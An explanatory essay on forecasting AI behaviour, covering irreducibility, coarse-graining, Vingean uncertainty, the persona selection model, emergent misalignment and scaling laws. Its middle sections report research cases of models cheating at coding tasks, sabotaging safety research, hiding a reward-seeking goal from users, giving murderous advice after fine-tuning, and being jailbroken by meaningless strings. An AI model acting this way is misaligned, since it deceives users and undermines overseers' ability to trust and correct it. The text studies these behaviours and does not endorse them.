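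### Systems with no shortcut

Even when a computer can answer a question, there may be no quick way to do it. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, calls this computational irreducibility. In *A New Kind of Science*, he gives the orbit of an idealised planet as an example of the opposite, because it has a straightforward formula. An astronomer can use the formula to calculate the planet's position a thousand years ahead without working through the days in between. If a system is irreducible, predicting its behaviour takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through.

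Wolfram argues that irreducibility is a deeper problem for prediction than chaos, because someone who knew the rules and the starting conditions perfectly would still have to compute every step to learn the outcome. In a chaotic system such as the weather, forecasts fail because nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly.

The philosopher Mark Bedau uses the same idea to define emergence. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls a feature of a whole system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. This kind of emergence isn't mysterious, since the parts produce the whole. Even an imaginary being with unlimited calculating power would have to run the simulation, though it would run it faster than we can.

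Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at the same time according to a fixed rule. Each cell in the Game of Life is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are.

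One pattern of five living cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. We can therefore predict, without running it, that after four million steps on an empty grid it will have moved a million cells. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, follows the same rule but expands irregularly and throws off debris, including gliders. Bedau asks whether it will grow forever and says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps, apart from gliders that keep travelling outwards.

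Philosophers disagree about whether emergence of this kind is a fact about the world or about what people know. *Varieties of Emergence* defines weak emergence as behaviour that is unexpected given the underlying principles, so a behaviour could stop being emergent once people learned to expect it. Bedau says his own definition doesn't depend on human limitations, but *Strengthening Weak Emergence* mentions critics who think it describes only our knowledge. The distinction matters for forecasting because more research can help if people lack knowledge, but not if there is no shortcut for predicting the behaviour. When a language model surprises its developers with a new ability, the surprise alone doesn't show whether they lacked knowledge or had no shortcut to find.

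There is plausibly no way to work out a large neural network's exact output with much less computation than running it, although this is unproven. Having to run the system is less of an obstacle for AI than for earthquake prediction, because developers can run a finished model thousands of times before releasing it, while geologists can't run a copy of the Earth to see where the next earthquake will be.

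Simulation helps less before a model exists, because developers must first train it, which may take months. It also helps less in predicting what a model will do after release, because the model will then be part of a larger system that includes millions of users, whom developers cannot copy. Yampolskiy quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who study the behaviour of machines, as saying that some behaviours of AI agents appear only when they interact with the world and with other agents.

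### Predictable at a coarser scale

People rarely need to know everything about a system, as Kurzweil's comparison with a gas suggests. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether irreducible systems might also be predictable if one ignored the details. They used the 256 simplest cellular automata, which Wolfram had studied.

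Each of these is a row of cells with the value 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers a rule by reading its eight results as a binary number. For example, these results make 10010010, which is 146:

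| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of centre | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three and recorded a 1 for a block only if all three of its cells were 1. Here is what happens to a row with nine 1s in the middle and 0s everywhere else:

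| Time | Cells under rule 146 | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| After 1 step | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| After 2 steps | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| After 3 steps | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

The blocks follow a much simpler rule, number 128, in which a 1 survives only if both its neighbours are also 1. Three steps of rule 146 always match one step of rule 128, because three 1s in a row can come only from five in a row, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a block is full after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were full at the start.

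A solid run of L cells loses one cell from each end at every step, so after t steps its length is L − 2t. We can therefore predict that a run of 2,001 cells will shrink to 201 after 900 steps without calculating the complicated pattern of cells around it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser descriptions like this for 240 of the 256 rules. They concluded that even an irreducible system can be predictable if the questions are coarse enough. As far as they knew, only rule 110 had been proved irreducible, so the other rules are weaker evidence for this conclusion. The coarse description they found for rule 110 is trivial. They recorded a 1 for the sequence 01010 and a 0 for every other block of five. Because 01010 can never appear under rule 110 after the start, they could correctly predict 0 forever. Rule 146 has a more interesting coarse description, but nobody had proved the rule irreducible.

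They did construct an example that was both irreducible and usefully predictable, by giving each cell a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits are easy to predict and the letters are not. This proves such systems can exist, but the example is rather artificial because the letters and digits do not affect each other.

A coarse forecast may also leave out what people want to know. If each cell under rule 146 starts randomly as 0 or 1, a block has a 1 in 512 chance of being full after three steps and 1 in 32,768 after six. So the forecast soon becomes 0 almost everywhere, while the cells still look random.

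Sometimes a coarse description keeps the information that matters. Israeli and Goldenfeld discuss rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Each 1 represents a car, which moves right if the next cell is empty and otherwise waits. They recorded only the number of cars in each pair of cells. These counts preserve the differences a driver would care about, between empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

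No one knows whether every automaton has a useful coarse description. Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't find any coarse description for 16 of the rules, including rule 30, though they suspected that a larger search would succeed. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched blocks of up to seven cells. Trying every way of summarising a seven-cell block, at a thousand tries a second, would have taken about 10²⁸ years, so they wrote an algorithm that abandons hopeless options early. They found 56 new links between pairs of rules but none for those 16, and knew of no way to prove that none exists.

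So some things about a system may be predictable even when there is no shortcut for predicting its details, but they may not be the important things. With AI too, someone has to find a summary that can be forecast, such as an error rate, and then check that it includes what people care about.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

An agent's skill makes some coarse predictions possible, because a skilled agent can reach the same end by many different routes. As an agent gets smarter, an observer becomes less sure of its actions and more sure of the result it will reach, an idea known as Vingean uncertainty. Chess ratings, for example, quantify how confident one can be that a player will win.

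In the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. A lead of 800 gives 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99, so the stronger player should score about 99 points over 100 games.

The weaker player can be almost certain that she will lose without being able to say how. Even if she could guess each of her opponent's moves half the time, which would be impressive, her chance of guessing 40 in a row would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

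A skilled player's moves are unpredictable in a different way from random ones. If the stronger player chose moves by rolling dice, the moves would be at least as hard to guess, but the weaker player would win. In a line that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky contrasts the "creative unpredictability of intelligence" with the noise of a random number generator.

But the forecast of 0.99 depends on a record of past games. Players earn their ratings against other rated players, and the formula summarises how such games tend to turn out. There may be no comparable record for an AI system that can do something no earlier system could. The forecast also covers only the result that the stronger player is trying to achieve. The weaker player can expect to lose, but she can't tell whether her queen will survive, because her opponent doesn't care about that.

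Yampolskiy makes a similar point about AI. There are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and he thinks most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. So even if we can expect a capable agent to finish a task, we may not be able to predict what else it will change along the way.

### When nobody knows the goal

The chess forecast also assumes that the stronger player wants to win. Suppose someone may have bribed him to lose. Let q be the probability that he is trying to win and s his expected score when he tries. If he is equally good at losing on purpose, his expected score is qs + (1 − q)(1 − s). With s = 0.99 and a 10% chance of a bribe, that is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. With a 50% chance of a bribe, it is 0.5, and his advantage in skill no longer helps predict the result.

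More skill makes this problem worse. If the two players are equally good, s is 0.5, and under the same assumption the expected score is 0.5 whatever the stranger wants. If he plays perfectly, s is 1 and the expected score is q. Predicting the outcome with a very capable agent therefore depends almost entirely on being right about its goal, whereas a mistake about a weak agent's goal matters less because the agent will often fail to achieve it anyway.

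The real world is also less well understood than chess, where even a weak player can list all the legal moves. The Arbital discussion describes agents that could win by using facts people don't know, with strategies nobody would recognise in advance as successful. It compares this to people in the tenth century trying to anticipate the twentieth, although both groups had the same kind of brain. Such surprises are more likely in human psychology, where much is still unknown, than in ordinary chemistry, so confidence about what a superintelligence *couldn't* do should depend on how well the field is understood.

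Some predictions are possible even when a system's goal is unknown. *Vingean uncertainty*, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, describes a hypothetical giant alien machine. People who found it might work out that its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Similarly, instrumental convergence suggests that a capable agent with long-term goals will collect energy and other resources. But people could not predict from this whether the agent would use the energy to cure diseases or to count grains of sand, which they would want to know before switching it on.

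Another consequence, which Yampolskiy quotes and Arbital calls Vinge's Principle, is that an agent designing another agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. Deep Blue's programmers could accept this because they knew its goal, but the developers of a language model have to infer its goals from how they trained it and how it behaves in tests.

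## The view that AI trained on human writing behaves like human characters

One way to infer a language model's goals is to ask what sort of person would behave as it does. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this often works. In their theory, someone using an AI assistant is talking to a character that the language model learned to play from human writing. If they are right, people can predict much of an assistant's conduct as a reader predicts what a character in a novel will do. This is the best case for thinking about AI in human terms, because it gives a reason why a system so unlike a brain would behave like a person.

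Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including the computer scientist Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous blogger janus in 2022, Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, and another blogger, nostalgebraist, in 2025. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) summarises the view shared by Andreas, janus and Shanahan that when a pre-trained model predicts a text, it in effect averages over the characters who might be producing it. The 2026 post by Marks and colleagues named the idea, stated it more exactly, and surveyed the evidence for it.

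### How a model comes to play a character

Much of the text a model learns to predict in pre-training is written by or about people with their own aims. In a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows.

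A base model can already work as a crude assistant. Developers give it a transcript of a conversation between a user and a character called the Assistant, and it writes the Assistant's next reply. One early method placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question. In post-training, developers adjust the weights so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. According to the theory, this training adds detail to the character, while the model remains something like its author. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose beliefs and goals people can discuss even though he isn't real.

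The theory describes training as a way of working out who the Assistant is:

1. Pre-training gives the model a wide range of possible characters, some of them more likely than others to be the Assistant.
2. Each training example pairs a request with a reply. Characters who would probably have given that reply become more likely, and the rest become less likely.
3. This leaves a narrower range of characters, so the earlier part of a conversation can still affect which one the user meets.
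4. To predict the system's behaviour, one asks what the Assistant would do.

Some odd behaviour fits this account well. Assistants explain the human taste for sugar by talking about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Developers probably had no reason to reward either behaviour.

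But the characters don't have to be human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is a standard example in human writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that post-training encouraged it. So even if the theory is right, an assistant may behave like a robot in a story, and knowing about real people won't be enough to predict it.

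### The emergent misalignment experiment

The result that drew the most attention to this view began by accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and Owain Evans, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and their colleagues were studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The model then described its approach to decisions as "bold", although nothing in the training data mentioned risk.

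Next they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw the data never mentioned. Afterwards the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, and its own alignment, meaning how well its goals match human values, at 40. It refused to give the researchers a napalm recipe, but in reply to harmless questions it said that AI should enslave humans, and advised someone who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the model behave badly in unrelated situations, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

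To measure this, the researchers had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions and about 6% on a broader set of 48. The second figure is the better guide to how far the misalignment had spread, because the researchers had picked the eight questions.

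They also varied the training data to find out what mattered:

| Further training | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None | Almost never |
| 6,000 examples of insecure code that the user didn't ask for | 20% on selected questions, about 6% on the broader set |
| 500 different examples of insecure code | Few |
| The same tasks with secure code | The effect disappeared |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | The effect mostly disappeared |
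| Complying with harmful requests | Much rarer than after insecure code |
| Number sequences containing 666 or 1488, a neo-Nazi code | Yes |

The result for 500 examples comes from The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Model size also mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked for code. Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that the newer GPT-4.1 showed a stronger effect. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand what is wrong with slipping a hidden flaw into a beginner's program.

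Before publishing, the team also surveyed researchers who didn't know the result. Evans said these researchers had not expected it, in reply to a critic on Twitter who called it unsurprising (*On Emergent Misalignment* reprints the exchange). In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he calls this "a little survey" and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. A small survey can't show how surprised the field was, but it is much better evidence than what people say they expected after learning the result.

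### Why a change of character would explain it

The persona selection model treats insecure code as evidence about the person who wrote it. Suppose the Assistant is either malicious, with a probability of 5%, or careful. A malicious character writes insecure code 60% of the time and a careful one 1% of the time. After one example of insecure code, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the Assistant is malicious:

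(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.03 / 0.0395 ≈ 76%

A malicious Assistant would also give malicious advice about husbands, so the change affects answers unrelated to programming. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the probability that the Assistant is malicious would stay at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95), or 5%. One example of secure code lowers it to about 2%. These invented numbers reproduce the main result and both code controls.

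Anthropic compares this to children, who learn something different from bullying than from playing a bully in a school play. In a more realistic experiment, the company trained a Claude model on its usual programming tasks, some of which the model could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers applied the idea by asking it to cheat during training, the model did not express this desire.

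The Bayesian calculation shouldn't be taken too literally. A second example of insecure code would raise the 76% to 99.5%, and 6,000 examples would make malice practically certain, yet the real model gave acceptable answers to most questions. The calculation also leaves out careless programmers. A reader of the post objected that most people who write insecure code mean no harm, so the theory could have explained a finding of no misalignment just as well. A co-author replied that the flaws in this dataset looked deliberate. For example, about a sixth of the examples gave every user of a computer full access to a file, though nobody had asked for that.

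Adding a third character shows that the objection is partly right. Suppose the Assistant has a 5% chance of being malicious, a 20% chance of being careless and a 75% chance of being careful, and that the careless character writes insecure code 30% of the time. One example of insecure code then raises the probability of malice from 5% to 31%, and of carelessness from 20% to 62%. Malice becomes more likely whenever malicious characters write insecure code more often than the average character does. So the theory predicts the direction of the change, but its size depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

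According to Evans, the model changes the whole character instead of learning one bad habit because human writing contains few people who sabotage Python programs but are kind and honest about everything else. His team saw a similar effect when they trained models on about 200 examples of 19th-century bird names that people no longer use. Some of the models, but not all, then behaved as if they were living in that century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention.

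### Evidence from inside the models

Marks and colleagues also rely on studies of what happens inside models. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A particular pattern in these numbers, called a feature, may correspond to a concept such as sarcasm. Researchers can add a feature to the activations or subtract it to see how the model's behaviour changes.

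In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI started with 2.1 million features of GPT-4o and tested the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made an ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The feature could also serve as a warning, because its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though behavioural tests showed nothing wrong at that level.

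The same team trained a reasoning model, one that writes out its thoughts before answering, by rewarding incorrect answers. A reward is only a number, so it carries much less information than thousands of written examples. The model became misaligned anyway, and its written thoughts sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". This suggests the training brought out a character the model could already play.

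Another group measured what it called persona vectors. The researchers had a model act out a trait such as evil, then act out its absence, and used the difference in activations to turn the trait up or down. The model's activations shift in the same direction whether the trait comes from an instruction or from training. A third group found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the activations that measures how much a model is behaving like its usual assistant. When a model plays a helpful human professional, its activations lie near the assistant's end. The axis already exists in base models, which is good evidence that developers don't build the Assistant from nothing.

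In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the harmful features. In four openly available models, adding a single feature could produce misalignment in up to 62% of answers. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that a model that had never read such stories would lack the features.

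Marks and colleagues caution that all this evidence may be skewed, because the features a model keeps from pre-training may be easier for people to interpret than those it learns later. Researchers would then mostly find features that support the theory.

Nadaf tested the theory against a rival account, in which training on bad code changes the weights in ways that happen to affect other behaviour too, without involving any character. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same replies twice, describing the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences largely overlapped across four unrelated subjects. Removing this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern changed nothing. Adding the shared pattern to the original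 model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

This is strong evidence that the misalignment depends on something the model had before the fine-tuning. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked the training itself and not just the spread of that behaviour. This model also didn't show the contrast that the Bayesian sum explains. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and versions trained on the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

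### Whether a misaligned model has one character

Several studies from 2026 suggest that the bad character a model shows after fine-tuning is inconsistent, which counts against the view that fine-tuning simply replaces a good character with a bad one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as well-behaved AI systems. This mismatch between behaviour and self-description isn't inhuman, since people also deceive themselves and others, but it means that nobody can rely on asking a model what its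 character is.

The bad behaviour can also be oddly narrow. Evans told 80,000 Hours about a model trained on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained poison. When asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Few stories contain a character who behaves badly only on maritime topics, so Evans's point about strange characters should have made this outcome unlikely. The theory can allow for it if the Assistant's character depends on the context, but then a tester has to know which contexts to try. Evans's team found that when the bad behaviour is requested during training, the model likewise passes ordinary tests but can still misbehave when a question resembles the training data.

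Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play any character. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after training on insecure code, though it could still follow simple instructions perfectly. However, training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so much of the increase came from fine-tuning itself, not from the insecure code.

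A theory about character also implies that superficial details of the training data shouldn't matter much. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the replies in the data largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and cure them again. Wang and colleagues had also reported a quick cure, using only 120 examples of secure code. Such cures are weak evidence that a good character has returned until researchers have ruled out superficial explanations such as reply length.

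### Mistakes that no person would make

Language models also make mistakes that are hard to imagine in a human character. Some that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Meaningless strings of words and punctuation can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

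Marks and colleagues reply by comparing the model to a novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better, but is still trying to portray the character. The mistake would count against the theory only if the words served some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. They think that models which miscount the Rs in "strawberry" are like the novelist who doesn't know better, and that the meaningless strings work like getting the novelist drunk.

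The reply is convincing when a model lacks the ability in question, as it may with counting letters. It is less convincing for the 3 + 5 = 8 example, because the model had just got the answer right. Marks and colleagues guess that the model went wrong because it was trying to portray an Assistant who is knowledgeable but also says "no" to questions that look like tricks. That may be true, but someone could explain almost any inconsistency by inventing conflicting traits for the Assistant.

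*R²A* (2026), which builds on the theory, has a formula that shows the difficulty. In simplified form:

P(response) = Σ P(character | context) × P(response | character, context)

The first factor is the chance that the model selects a given character, and the second is the chance that it then produces the response while playing that character. A supporter can credit human-looking responses to the first factor and blame bizarre ones on the second, so the theory is testable only if researchers measure the two separately. For instance, if a mistake comes from a lack of ability, the base model should make it too, and it should become rarer as models improve. A strange mistake that persisted in very capable models and regularly served some purpose would be evidence against the theory.

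One known effect is harder to reconcile with this view. Researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any numbers that might relate to owls. A second model trained on these sequences also came to prefer owls, about 60% of the time. The effect is much stronger when both models come from the same base model, which suggests that the numbers contain no hidden meaning that any reader could pick up. Evans admits that the effect makes no sense in human terms, since a person who came to love owls wouldn't start continuing number sequences differently. It also occurs in tiny networks that only recognise handwriting and have no human characters to select from. So a training example can change a model in ways unrelated to what sort of person would have written it.

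### Whether only the character has goals

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the model might have goals as well. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities:

- The model is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but wants nothing itself.
- A simple mechanism, which they call a router, chooses between characters and may serve a goal that none of them has.
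- A second human-like character is playing the Assistant, as an actor would, and may distort the part.
- The model is telling a story in which a helpful Assistant later goes bad.
- The model is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has alien goals of its own.

If the last of these is true, the Assistant's personality could be a poor guide to what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A router could also cause trouble. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then be deceiving users even though neither Alice nor Bob lied, and a method for detecting lies by characters might miss the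 deception.

The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, as a base model might. This counts against the view that the model is a shoggoth always pursuing its own ends. In another test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and the task of planning to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The model then had to continue the user's message by saying how the coin had landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many such pairs of tasks, its base model typically gave each side about a 50% chance.

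The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected words that weren't the Assistant's. The model itself may have acquired the preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to every character the model plays. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations favour one view much over another. Evans told 80,000 Hours that his current guess is that models have little agency apart from their characters.

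*ANIMASK* (2026) measured a milder influence by having six models play characters from 40 books and scripts. At 3,846 decision points, it compared each character's choice with what the model did without the character. In about three-quarters of cases, the model's default was something the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model tended to hold back when the character would have pressed on. This shows that knowing the character isn't enough to predict how far the model will go, though it doesn't show that the model has secret goals.

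### Whether heavier training weakens the theory

The theory depends on post-training making fairly small changes to what pre-training produced. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, can make larger changes. With it, networks that started with random weights and never saw a human game have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, so their skill in pursuing a goal can't have come from human characters. With enough reinforcement learning, language models might also learn to pursue goals in ways that don't come from human characters.

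Marks and colleagues think training will tend to reuse the characters a model already has, since that is easier than building a new kind of agent. They compare this to evolution turning the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. They expect the tendency to weaken if developers train models on work very unlike anything in human writing, such as controlling hundreds of scattered factories. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression, which they did not measure, was that the theory had not become less useful. Anthropic says it is more confident that the theory describes an important part of current systems than that it will hold for future ones.

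Evans describes a possible sign of change in Anthropic's cheating experiment, where the model sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful. Lying about one's motives is very human, but wanting reward for its own sake sounds more like a product of reinforcement learning. That desire could also have come from human writing about AI, which discusses machines of this kind.

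### What the theory predicted in advance

The persona selection model explained much of its supporting evidence after the fact. Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment a year before Marks and colleagues published their post, and one of the post's authors has said that the result helped change his mind. Andreas and janus had published the underlying idea in 2022, but the researchers in the survey didn't foresee what training a model on insecure code would do. Evans's team discovered the effect of the old bird names by accident too.

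Other results came closer to being predictions. To find out whether harmless data could produce a harmful character, Evans's team trained a model on 90 facts that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music, without naming him or mentioning politics. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. Evans says they adjusted the set-up a bit to make it work, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

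The best example is the post's recommendation to add descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the training data, on the grounds that models will learn from role models as children do. After a draft of the post was finished, another group published an experiment on this question. They found that extra descriptions of good AI behaviour during pre-training led to better-behaved assistants, and extra descriptions of bad behaviour led to worse ones.

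The theory has been less useful for predicting when misalignment will spread. Anthropic's model became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat at programming, but when Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned. Nobody has derived that difference from the theory. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that, on a set of artificial tasks, misalignment spread further from tasks the model had already learned to do well, a predictor that doesn't involve characters. A supporter of the theory could sensibly explain this result, though again only after the fact, by saying that a wrong reply is stronger evidence of malice when it comes from someone who knows the right one.

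## Whether new abilities appear without warning as models grow

Theories about a model's character concern what it will choose to do. Developers also want to know what it will be able to do, ideally before training it. They train families of language models that differ mainly in size, so researchers can test the argument about emergence by checking whether the behaviour of the small models predicts that of the large ones, even though nobody can test whether there is a shortcut for predicting complex systems in general.

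### Scaling laws

The basic measure of a model's pre-training is its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

C is the amount of computation used in training, and C₀ is a constant that depends partly on how one splits text into tokens. The exponent α, which was about 0.05, sets how fast the loss falls as C grows. The formula assumes that the developer has enough data and chooses the best model size for the computation available. It is a power law, so multiplying C by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same proportion. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89.

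A language model's loss falls slowly but very regularly as the computation used to train it increases. The constants that Kaplan and colleagues measured give a loss of about 2.66 for a model trained with 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which corresponds to a typical probability of 7% for the correct next token. Ten times as much computation raises this probability to just over 9%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the original computation.

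The loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) therefore gives the loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models.

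Forecasts made this way have been accurate. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a power law that OpenAI fitted to smaller models correctly predicted GPT-4's final loss. Marin, an open research project, registered a forecast of the loss for its largest Delphi model in advance, using 300 times less computation than the model needed. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to Marin Community's page for a smaller Delphi model, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

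### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

The abilities people want from a model, such as adding up a bill or writing a program, didn't seem to improve as smoothly as its loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) illustrated this with results from OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80%.

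Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day. The loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of it, so a model can suddenly get much better at them with hardly any effect on the loss.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which took up to about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, did no better than chance. Google's PaLM beat chance when trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

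PaLM succeeded on this test mainly because it was bigger, and it kept the same type of design as GPT-3. GPT-3's developers had wrongly suspected that their model failed because of its design or its training objective, and had suggested building one that reads the text on both sides of a word. The flat scores had looked like evidence of a limit, but they rose once models were large enough.

The amount of training computation at which an ability appeared also differed between model families. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² operations, but Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. Wei and colleagues said that better training data might let smaller models gain an ability, so a threshold that is correct for one family may be wrong for another.

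### How the scoring can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

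| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

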